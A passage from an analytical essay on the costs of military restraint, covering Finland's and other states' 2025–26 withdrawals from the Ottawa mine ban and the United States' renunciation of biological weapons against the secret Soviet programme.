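Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the 2024–25 review is secret, and the defence ministry published only a memorandum on its unclassified parts. The Finnish Red Cross, Suomen Punainen Risti (2025), thought the draft bill should not go to parliament in that form because the reasons it gave were inadequate. Linnainmäki and his colleagues also regretted the secrecy and saw no acute need to hurry, though they thought the withdrawal itself was a necessary response to Russia. The greater threat and Russia's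 use of infantry seem enough to explain a change of mind, but the public record does not show how effective the Defence Forces now expect the mines to be.

### The military case for the mines

The fullest public argument comes from the Finnish parliament's Defence Committee, which read the classified review. In *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp* (2025), the committee (Puolustusvaliokunta) argued that Finland cannot put troops or expensive weapons everywhere along its 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, but that mines let it spread some defence across the whole country at a reasonable price. Mines delay attackers and push them towards prepared firing positions, giving mobile troops time to respond.

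Mines also work when the enemy jams communications. The committee noted that explosives with modern sensors had also been used in the war in Ukraine, but that they were more expensive, needed constant maintenance and were vulnerable to jamming. Many drones have the same drawbacks. A drone can watch a valley and attack whoever enters it, but somebody has to keep it supplied and in contact, day and night, for as long as the valley matters. Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines* reports that Antti Häkkänen, the Finnish defence minister, said the war had shown that drones had not replaced traditional weapons and that infantry remained very relevant.

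*Facing Russia's Threat, European Nations Reject Landmine Ban* (Embree and Groves, 2025), written for an American conservative think tank, cites a 2003 NATO study that credited anti-personnel mines with protecting anti-vehicle minefields and freeing troops for use elsewhere. It also cites the US State Department, which wrote in 2004 that the mines let a commander shape the battlefield. Embree and Groves consider the mines central to protecting South Korea from a massed attack by the North.

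Mine fear is the weakest part of the Finnish argument. The committee insists that no other system can replace it, but also describes Russia as using infantry without regard for losses. SaferGlobe objects that fear works poorly against an army that doesn't try to avoid deaths. This somewhat weakens the claim that mines would deter a Russian commander, but it matters less on the battlefield, where frightened soldiers may slow down regardless of what their commander thinks. Mine casualties also reduce a commander's force, even if the commander accepts the losses.

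Another difficulty is that the mines Finland might buy could resemble weapons it already had. The committee expected modern mines would probably need remote control, some ability to identify targets and a reliable way to switch them off. SaferGlobe argues that such mines would come close to explosives the convention permits. Finland gave up the simple pressure mine, so if it ended up with weapons that a soldier must fire, the ban would have deprived it of very little.

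### What other wars show

The best-known case against the mines is the Red Cross study of 1996. Patrick Blagden, a British brigadier and career combat engineer, wrote most of it, and 55 active and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed its conclusions by August 1997. The study examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in deciding the outcome. Determined infantry crossed minefields, as the Chinese did in Korea and young Iranian volunteers did in the war with Iraq. One Indian general estimated that in the wars between India and Pakistan, well-trained troops lost only 1 to 3 per cent of their men when breaching minefields.

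The Red Cross had already called for a ban in 1994, and its study relied on public sources. The larger problem is that the study tested whether mines decide wars, which very few small weapons do. General Sir Hugh Beach, a British engineer officer quoted in the study, gave a more useful estimate. He thought the mines slightly increased both the delay from anti-vehicle minefields and the casualties from breaching them. He judged this "simply not worth the candle" given the suffering the mines caused.

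Roy and Friesen (1999), in *Historical Uses of Antipersonnel Landmines*, reached a similar but more balanced view for Canada's defence department. They concluded that a combination of tanks, aircraft, artillery and machine guns was at least as efficient as the mines and could replace them. But they also found that the mines made movement difficult for small units, especially when used with anti-vehicle mines, and affected the pace of operations. Casualty counts omit much of this effect, because nobody records the patrols that mines deterred.

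#### Kuwait, 1991

Critics of anti-personnel mines often cite the Gulf War. Iraq laid an estimated nine million anti-personnel and anti-tank mines in Kuwait. The American-led coalition went around most of the minefields and used ploughs and explosive hoses to clear paths through the rest. One American division expected to break through in 18 hours and did it in two.

Roy and Friesen explain that this was a poor test because the Iraqis did not patrol and defend their barriers properly, and the coalition had overwhelming superiority in the air and in firepower. Anti-vehicle mines also failed in Kuwait, yet the Red Cross study accepts that they have military value in general. The failure in Kuwait therefore cannot prove that anti-personnel mines have no military value.

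The Americans also used mines in that war. *Military Operations* (2002), a GAO audit for a member of Congress, found that they took 2.2 million to the region and used about 118,000. Aircraft scattered nearly all of these, in a mixture of anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines set to destroy themselves after hours or days. The Pentagon gave the auditors no evidence that any of the mines had killed Iraqis, destroyed equipment or restricted Iraqi movement. Some American commanders were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass, because they feared accidents and loss of mobility.

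Mines of Iraqi or unknown origin killed or injured 81 Americans, or 6 per cent of the 1,364 American casualties. The true number may have been higher, because the services could not establish the exact cause of every casualty. The figures do not separate the two kinds of mine.

The Department of Defense said the draft contained factual inaccuracies and speculation. The auditors replied that the department had offered no alternative data. They did not set out to judge the military usefulness of mines, and many of the records were lost or incomplete. The audit therefore shows only that the Pentagon could not demonstrate a benefit, not that there was none. Mines also mainly help a defender, and the Americans were attacking for most of the ground war.

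#### The Australian minefield in Vietnam

A minefield can also do more harm to the army that laid it than to the enemy. In 1967 Australian forces laid an 11-kilometre barrier of American-made M16 anti-personnel mines in Phuoc Tuy Province in southern Vietnam. The Viet Cong dug up many of the mines and re-laid them where Australians would walk. Tollefsen and Evans, two Red Cross officials who updated the military argument in November 2025, report that mines from the barrier killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250 by the end of 1971. That was around 10 per cent of all Australian casualties in the war.

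The problem arose because the Australians had too few troops to watch the whole barrier, not because they kept poor records. Australia's defence minister wrote to the Red Cross in 1996 that his country's engineers had scrupulously fenced, marked and recorded their minefields in Vietnam. Finland would be laying mines on its own territory with far more soldiers, so its risk is probably lower, but part of its case for mines is also that they would cover ground it cannot watch.

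#### Ukraine since 2022

Mines had their greatest recent success in Russia's defensive lines in southern Ukraine. The Finnish Defence Committee notes that Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive had great difficulty breaking through belts of anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines, obstacles and fortifications. It found that mines had worked well when the defenders combined them with artillery, drones and counterattacks. Iraq failed to provide such covering fire in 1991.

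Tollefsen and Evans reply that analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war, by the Russian defence ministry and a Norwegian military research institute, contain no significant evidence of a measurable advantage from anti-personnel mines. They add that reports on the fighting rarely distinguish anti-personnel mines from other mines. This weakens their own argument as well as the Finnish one, because if analysts do not separate the two, they would not have noticed an advantage from anti-personnel mines even if it existed.

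Drones now do much of what anti-personnel mines did. Tollefsen and Evans cite an estimate that drones cause 80 per cent of troop casualties, and note that they now produce the constant fear that mines once did. They also describe a German anti-vehicle mine that attacks from beside the road and needs no anti-personnel mines to guard it. Their price comparison is less convincing, because it sets an American artillery shell full of scatterable mines, at about $13,500 in today's money, against surveillance systems costing about $2,000. The mines that Finland destroyed were much simpler, and the Red Cross gave $3 as the price of a cheap mine in the 1990s.

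Older predictions about infantry have proved unreliable. The 1996 study forecast that any attack on Finland or Sweden would be mainly armoured and would bring modern breaching equipment, and it described infantry attacks on foot as increasingly rare. It also quoted a 1994 Pentagon-commissioned study, which concluded that anti-personnel mines would be highly useful only if the user was on the defensive and the attackers got close, dismounted, assaulted on foot and manoeuvred separately from their armoured vehicles. The study called such fighting unlikely in future wars, but much of the fighting in Ukraine has followed this pattern.

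Even so, favourable conditions do not show how much the mines achieved. If artillery and drones destroy the clearing vehicles, engineers have to work on foot, and anti-personnel mines can then protect the anti-vehicle mines as intended. But the same drones can see and kill the engineers. The evidence is consistent with the mines adding modest value, and more against massed infantry or where the defender is short of drones and shells. There is little evidence that a well-equipped army would lose a war because it lacked these mines.

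### Shelter under an ally that kept them

A state that gives up a weapon may also be able to rely on an ally that keeps it. By early 2025, every NATO member except the United States had given up anti-personnel mines. This looks like an easy form of restraint, since the other members could avoid using mines themselves while the United States used them on their behalf.

American mines probably provided little of the protection that convention members in NATO received from the United States. The convention forbids its members to encourage anyone to use anti-personnel mines, so these allies cannot simply ask the United States to use them. By 2002, according to the GAO, American policy allowed the use of the older, long-lasting types only in Korea. NATO took little part in carrying out the convention because its members had no common position on it. The United States protected these allies mainly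 through its forces as a whole, which made an attack on them less likely and gave them other weapons to fight with. An ally can therefore lower p as well as improve the substitutes. Because Germany was deep inside the alliance, its years without anti-personnel mines provide little evidence of how much the same decision would weaken a country that stood alone.

Finland does not fit well with the idea that allies can fully substitute for mines. It gave up its mines in 2012, while it was outside NATO, and decided to take them back in 2025, two years after joining. The Defence Committee said that NATO expects each member to maintain its own defences, and that outside help for Ukraine had not always come in time or in sufficient quantity. The government also wanted Finland to be ready to begin any battle with its own resources. Mines are useful in the first days of a war, even if allied aircraft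 and brigades may decide a long one. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention, but its border is much shorter and it has planned its defence within NATO since 1949.

Ukraine had no such alliance. It joined the convention in 2005. Embree and Groves recount that after the Russian invasion it turned to the United States, which is not a member, for anti-personnel mines. The American stockpile became a reserve for Ukraine, although the convention forbids members to acquire these mines from anyone.

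Leaving the convention creates the opposite problem, since most of Finland's allies remain bound by it. SaferGlobe asks whether those allies could take part in exercises that involve mines, and what would happen to Nordic cooperation if a Norwegian soldier died in a Finnish minefield. It also fears that Finland would get less help with clearing Russian mines after a war, though the government notes that countries outside the convention also give and fund such help. The Defence Committee heard that the problem could be solved for the Swedish-led NATO force planned for Finland, but it urged the government to agree on rules with the allies as soon as possible. If those rules kept allied troops out of some sectors, Finland could use mines there but would lose some of the allied help that had made it easier to do without them.

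## How quickly restraint can be undone: the mine ban withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

A state loses little by giving up a weapon if it can get the weapon back before a war. Finland's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention took effect six months after it gave notice, but it may have to wait two more years for new mines. Ukraine could not lawfully leave because it was already at war.

### Six months' notice, except in wartime

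Any member may withdraw from the convention, but it must notify the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months after the Secretary-General receives the notice. If the state is in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound by the convention until the conflict ends.

The Ottawa Convention requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons but sets no standard for them. An early draft copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a departing state must describe extraordinary events that it believes have jeopardised its supreme interests. According to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Mine Convention Withdrawals* (2025), by the West Point law professor Sean Watts, the negotiators dropped this test.

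A state that is at war when its notice period ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over, even if it gave notice in peacetime. Finland gave notice on 10 July 2025, and its withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026. Had Russia attacked in November and the war continued into the new year, Finland would have had to fight without anti-personnel mines. A member that wants to use mines in a future war therefore has to give notice at least six months before the war starts, and governments seldom know when that will be.

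The wartime clause stops states from dropping the ban when they are most tempted to lay mines. It also gives a member with a dangerous neighbour a reason to leave early, because it cannot leave during a war. Some members may therefore have left sooner than they would have under a looser rule.

Even after leaving the mine ban, Finland is still bound by an older protocol that restricts mines without banning them. The Finnish parliament's Defence Committee notes that this protocol forbids undetectable mines, forbids long-lasting mines outside marked areas, and requires users to clear their mines once they no longer need them.

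### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine has been fighting Russia in some form since 2014, so it may have lost the ability to withdraw eight years before the full-scale invasion. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. A state that suspends a treaty remains a member but claims that its obligations temporarily do not apply, in this case until the war ends.

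The convention has no provision for suspension. Its members also promised "never under any circumstances" to use the mines, which includes war. If a state at war could suspend the convention, the clause that delays wartime withdrawals would have no effect. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the members met in Geneva in December 2025, without Ukraine, and affirmed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Landmine Monitor (2025) also calls Ukraine's attempt to suspend it unlawful.

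Russia never joined the convention, and Ukraine's foreign ministry, quoted in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), says that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". Watts thinks a Ukrainian decision to withdraw would be entirely understandable, given the infantry assaults its troops face, but concludes that the convention still binds Ukraine.

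The ban has not kept Ukraine from using mines. In 2024 its government said it fully complied with the convention and was investigating reports of mine use by its forces. But it still held old stocks, having missed its 2010 deadline for destroying them, and the United States announced two transfers of mines to it in November and December 2024. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Landmine Monitor's 2026 edition found Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. This makes it hard to tell how much the ban weakened Ukraine militarily. Ukraine probably got fewer mines, and got them later, because the convention forbade most of its European supporters to supply them.

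### The five withdrawals

Lithuania had already left a related treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter small explosives over an area. Its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuanian officials said they needed to deter an invasion, strengthen the country's defences quickly and work more easily with allies that have cluster munitions. They also pointed out that other states had not joined and that the weapons had improved. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the withdrawal unprecedented.

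Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban. They cited worsening security on a "vulnerable Eastern Flank" and wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" in their weapons. They also said leaving would send a clear message that they were prepared to defend their territory. On 1 April, Finland announced that it also planned to leave.

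| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before these five. Eritrea announced its withdrawal in 2023 but reversed the decision within months. Abramson describes the five exits as the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

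Finland formally explained its withdrawal by saying that security had deteriorated and that it had to be able to fight a long, large-scale war. The Defence Committee wanted the government to tell the world that Russia's aggression was the only reason. Both explanations concern future risks, and neither includes any harm Finland had already suffered from lacking the mines. The committee also thought that the mere possibility of Finnish mines would make an attacker less certain. If so, leaving the treaty benefited Finland even before it bought any mines.

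### A quicker reversal in Washington

The United States never joined the convention, so it could change its policy without giving notice. President Clinton championed a ban early on but kept his country out, arguing that it still needed the mines in Korea. Some later presidents tightened the policy and others loosened it. Abramson finds that American forces nevertheless used the mines only once in the years that followed, in Afghanistan in 2002, and that the country produced no new ones.

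In 2022 President Biden adopted a restrictive policy on mines, and in 2024 he made a "limited exception" to it by transferring mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, rescinded the policy in a memo that allows American forces to deploy mines anywhere in the world. It also lets regional commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time but which the convention also bans.

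American restraint was the easiest kind to end because it rested on a policy that one official could cancel, and the United States had kept a stockpile. Finland, by contrast, had accepted a legal waiting period and destroyed nearly all its mines.

### From exit to new mines

Finland destroyed the last of the mines it had scheduled for destruction in August 2015. In October 2026 its Defence Forces said they wanted to buy a million new ones, almost exactly as many as they had before, for about 100 million euros. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026), which carried a news agency interview with Colonel Riku Mikkonen, the army's inspector of engineers, says that the new mines will be of the same two kinds as the old ones: pressure mines, and tube mines that soldiers fix to a tree, for example, and connect to a tripwire. Both kinds would clearly have been illegal under the convention, although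 critics of the withdrawal had argued that modern replacements might turn out much like the remote-controlled explosives it permits.

Finland might have had to spend part of the hundred million euros even if it had never joined the treaty, to replace some of its oldest mines. The old mines followed a 1960s design and, according to Mikkonen, mines keep for more than fifty years in storage.

The timetable runs from Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine to the planned start of Finnish production.

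| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine to Finland's decision | February 2022 to April 2025 | 37 months |
| Decision to formal notice | April to July 2025 | 3 months |
| Notice period | July 2025 to January 2026 | 6 months |
| Exit to start of production | January 2026 to some time in 2028 | 24 to 35 months |

Finland spent much longer deciding whether to withdraw than it had to wait for the withdrawal to take legal effect. In June 2022 the Defence Forces told parliament that anti-personnel mines were not critical or indispensable, and the defence minister did not order a new review until the summer of 2024. Once the government had decided, parliament approved the withdrawal in less than three months.

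The six-month notice period still delayed the new mines. The convention forbids members to develop or produce them, so Finland could not prepare a factory during that time. In August 2025 Mikkonen said planning for the return of the mines would begin in January, UNITED24 Media reported.

Published target dates for the first mines have slipped. In July 2025 the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania, Finland pivot to landmine production, potentially supplying to Ukraine, Reuters reports* (2025) gave 2026 as the start of production in both countries. In January 2026, according to the Reuters reporter Anne Kauranen, the Defence Forces aimed to have the first new mines and their training equipment "in the course of 2027". By October the goal was to start production in Finland in 2028.

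The schedule has probably slipped by about a year, although the last two dates are compatible. In January the Defence Forces were also watching for supplies from abroad, so a first batch could arrive in 2027 and a Finnish factory could open the year after. But Mikkonen said in October that there were few possible foreign sellers, since most of Finland's partners still belong to the convention. The army had also signed no contracts and was still asking Finnish companies whether they were interested.

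The Moscow Times' *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных мин* (2026) reported that Finland would finish restocking by 2028. That would require companies that had no contracts in October 2026 to make a million mines in little more than a year. Mikkonen's account, in which production starts only in 2028, is more credible.

The Defence Committee heard that Finland's capacity to make explosives was exceptionally good after an expansion that began in 2022, and that testing and approval take the most time in developing a mine. The committee warned that companies might lose customers in countries that disapprove of the mines, so it wanted the Defence Forces to lead the work and sign long contracts. Mikkonen nonetheless counts about half a dozen Finnish companies with the capacity to make mines.

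In February 2026 Latvia signed a preliminary agreement with a German company for a factory that will make anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa Convention never banned. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Memorandum of Understanding signed for the establishment of an anti-tank mine production* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected opening date. A two-year wait therefore seems normal for starting mine production, whether or not a treaty once prohibited it. The convention delayed Finland mainly by making it destroy its stocks, which would otherwise have been available at once.

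In the meantime, the exit allowed Finland's army to use its directional fragmentation charges as mines, set off by the victim instead of a soldier. Euromaidan Press' *Helsinki plans domestic landmine manufacturing* reports that training for this was to begin in early 2026. Finland also reported 15,591 old mines kept for training. At three mines per metre of front, the density of a traditional minefield, they would cover about five kilometres of a 1,340-kilometre border.

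### Civilian casualties, clearance and the norm

The withdrawals came as casualties were rising. The 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded munitions in 2025, up from 6,279 in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reports that 1,955 of them were killed. Civilians made up about 84 per cent of the casualties, and half of those civilians were children.

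The five withdrawals did not cause this increase, because they took effect at the very end of 2025 or later. Finland says it will not lay mines in peacetime. Myanmar, with 1,891 casualties, and Syria, with 1,602, account for half the total, and neither has joined the convention. The total includes casualties from homemade mines and unexploded shells. Factory-made anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020.

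Finnish mines would endanger civilians mainly during and after a war on Finnish soil. A minister told the Finnish parliament that the army would as a rule lay them in areas from which it had evacuated civilians. Mikkonen says the army will know where its mines are and be able to clear them. It can probably keep good records of minefields it lays in advance, but accurate records will be harder to keep for mines laid during a retreat, or in ground that the enemy then captures and shells. Finland had mine accidents after the Second World War, most of them in Lapland.

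Clearing a mine costs far more than buying one. International donors gave $571 million for clearance in 2024, and members of the convention reported destroying at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines that year, which is more than $5,000 per mine. This figure is crude because the money also pays for removing other munitions and for searching land that turns out to have none. It also leaves out what affected countries spend themselves. Clearing a well-mapped field should be much cheaper, but even at a fifth of that price, removing 100,000 mines would cost about as much as Finland plans to pay for a million. The Defence Committee argues that any land where armies have fought will need clearing anyway. That is true, but anti-personnel mines make the work slower and more dangerous.

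The damage to the norm against mines is harder to measure. Members of the convention have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, traces the withdrawals partly to the American transfers to Ukraine, and thinks leaving is "highly unlikely to provide a significant military advantage". In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* (2026), Iain Overton objects that the purchase will further erode international protections for civilians. At the Geneva meeting, the members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak.

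Watts rejects the idea that leaving betrays the law of war, arguing that states wrote an exit clause into the convention because they expected that some might one day need it. The argument has some merit, since a government may be more willing to join a treaty it can leave. But a ban that members can drop when threatened gives their neighbours less reassurance and less reason to disarm.

So far only countries near Russia have withdrawn, and the convention still has 162 members. Lebanon joined recently although it borders Israel and Syria, neither of which is a member. The Marshall Islands ratified in March 2025, but this is weak evidence about restraint under threat, because the country has no armed forces or land borders and the United States is responsible for its defence.

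### Whether the restraint had been costly

It can make sense for a government to join a treaty and later leave it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having mines in a war would be worth 10 to a state and that treaty membership brings a political gain of 0.3. If the chance of war is 1 per cent, the expected loss from lacking mines is 0.1, so membership is worthwhile. At 5 per cent the expected loss is 0.5, so the state does better to leave. The gain and the expected loss are equal at 3 per cent. An exit therefore shows that the government thinks the balance has changed, but not that its earlier restraint did much harm.

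The history of the five countries mostly fits this reading. Watts notes that Poland and the Baltic states did not seem to face a serious threat of invasion when they joined the treaty, and had recently entered NATO. None of the five fought a war on its own territory while it was a party to the treaty. Finland took more than three years after the invasion of Ukraine to decide to leave, and probably would not have waited that long if its commanders had thought the mines essential. According to LRT's *After leaving Ottawa Convention, Lithuania eyes domestic landmine production* (2025), Lithuania plans to spend 500 million euros over ten years on anti-tank mines, which it could have bought without leaving the treaty.

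It is too early to conclude that restraint did Finland no harm. The danger had risen by 2022, and Finland will probably not have new mines in quantity before 2028. It can tolerate the gap partly because Russia's army is busy in Ukraine, and because Finland joined NATO in 2023. If the chance of war were 2 per cent a year, a country that needed three years to leave the convention and rearm would have about a 6 per cent chance of having to fight without the mines. Finland could also see the threat grow during the war in Ukraine. Ukraine had no such warning before 2014, and it could no longer leave the convention once the fighting began.

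## When the rival secretly continues: biological weapons after 1969

Unlike the countries that left the mine ban, which announced their departure and waited six months, the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, stayed in it, and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme any country has had. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. For most of the next twenty years it did not know that its restraint was one-sided, and it learned how large the Soviet programme was only in 1989.

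### Why Nixon gave up the weapon

In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, President Richard Nixon's secretary of defence, asked for a review of American chemical and biological weapons. The *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* states that the country had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on them. According to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird also wanted his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW" because it lumped two separate programmes together. Treating them separately allowed the government to drop biological weapons and keep chemical ones.

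The National Security Council met on 18 November. A week later Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. He attached no conditions. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Henry Kissinger ordered an annual review of the remaining research.

The reviewers had concluded that biological weapons offered no compelling military advantage. Nixon called their consequences "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable", which made the weapons hard to fit into a war plan. The United States also had nuclear weapons. William Safire, a Nixon speechwriter, later recalled the president saying that America would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. Nuclear weapons were the best substitute and already did almost everything biological weapons could do, so the added military value of biological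 weapons was close to zero.

Biological weapons could add a lot to the arsenal of a poor country without nuclear weapons. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker suggests that American planners feared such countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. Tucker therefore calls Nixon's renunciation a misleading message, meant to persuade other governments that the weapons were not worth the effort. He adds that Nixon was then under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam.

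If Tucker is right, the United States gave up a weapon that worked but it could do without, and it stood to gain if others gave it up too. The message did not persuade Iraq or South Africa, which both started biological weapons programmes in the 1980s. It may have discouraged other governments, but nobody can count how many.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. According to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

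The convention bans developing, making, acquiring and stockpiling biological weapons, but permits work on germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory may therefore look similar from the outside. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had little reason to insist on inspections. It had already given up biological weapons, so the treaty required almost nothing more of it, and a weak Soviet promise seemed better than none. That reasoning was sound as far as American weapons were concerned, but it didn't account for the possibility that the promise would make Western governments less watchful.

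### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet programme began in 1928, long before the American one. Leitenberg finds that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the very end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

The Soviet files on the decision remain closed, so historians have had to reconstruct the reasons for it from scientists' recollections. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision mainly to two men. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West after Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not sure that the quotation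 is genuine, though most of the scientists he interviewed agreed on Ovchinnikov's role.

General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought it ineffective and saw no need for biological weapons now that the Soviet Union had so many nuclear ones. Much the same argument had prevailed in Washington. The officers lost partly because Smirnov and Ovchinnikov could point to alleged American work on new kinds of biological weapon.

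The expanded programme included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, puts the programme's staff at 65,000. Besides its stored weapons, the government had, according to Leitenberg, at least seven or eight plants ready to begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order, if a major war seemed likely.

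Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and reported to a directorate of the General Staff. The disguise was plausible because the Soviet Union had a large, genuine industry making medicines by similar methods. Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal.

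### Whether Moscow thought Washington was cheating

The United States let American and foreign reporters watch the destruction of its stocks. In August 1972 it also showed a Soviet delegation round former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later described compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons.

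American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After November 1969 they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the deception had stopped by the middle of that year.

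Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports. They thought it might have led to the great expansion of Soviet anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He pointed out that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and are poor evidence about 1971. His interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists are better evidence. The deception may also have enlarged one part of the programme without causing the violation.

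Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but did not necessarily tell the people below them. Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies, which nobody in Moscow could easily disprove. The lack of inspections therefore also hurt the United States, which was complying but had no accepted way to prove it.

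American restraint may have encouraged the Soviet programme in one respect. Zilinskas thinks that part of the programme's attraction was the prospect of a weapon that no rival knew of or could defend against, and this prospect improved once the Americans had stopped. But Nixon's decision may also have strengthened the position of Soviet officers who thought biological weapons useless.

Neither effect seems large. The men behind the expansion would have wanted money, influence and parity with Western science whatever Nixon did. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named China as the likely target. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and American restraint could not remove that motive. If the United States had continued, Smirnov could have cited a real American programme instead of an imaginary one, and Soviet scientists would have had more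 to copy. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 could already be seen in the earlier American programme, some of whose details the Pentagon had carelessly published. Nixon's decision probably had little effect on the Soviet programme, and may have slowed it slightly.

### An accident, a defector and an admission

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives had they known. The news reached the West that autumn and stunned intelligence analysts, who had completely missed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

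The analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the facility and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, from a file of March 1980, records that an interagency committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks, but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

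The cause of the outbreak remained in dispute until after the Cold War. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a study in *Science*, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The accident could reveal only one site, and the scale of the Soviet program became clear in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet institute, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

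The Soviet violation continued after its discovery. In March 1990, Britain and the United States asked Moscow to close the programme, and Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when their leaders and senior officials pressed the matter. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. The National Security Archive has posted a memo on biological weapons that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent him on 15 May 1990. In 1985, Gorbachev had openly halted Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the Americans to do the same.

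Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its military biological laboratories. Talks on the visits collapsed in 1996, and under Vladimir Putin the government again claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

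### What the United States lost

By 1990 the Soviet Union had stocks of biological weapons, tested delivery systems and reserve factories, while the United States had no offensive programme. But this lead could harm the United States only through what the weapons let the Soviet Union do.

There is no sign that the Soviet Union's biological weapons affected any crisis. A government cannot threaten a rival with something it denies having, and Zilinskas points out that the Soviet Union gave up the weapons' deterrent value by hiding them. Germany's nerve agents were equally useless as a deterrent in 1944, when Churchill considered a gas attack without knowing they existed.

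It is harder to judge how dangerous the Soviet weapons would have been in a war. Leitenberg finds that the Soviet bombers and spray systems could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He and Zilinskas also concluded that the Soviet military never completed the long-range biological missile described in earlier reports. Europe, NATO's forces there and China were at risk. American restraint may therefore have exposed America's allies and its troops abroad more than the American population.

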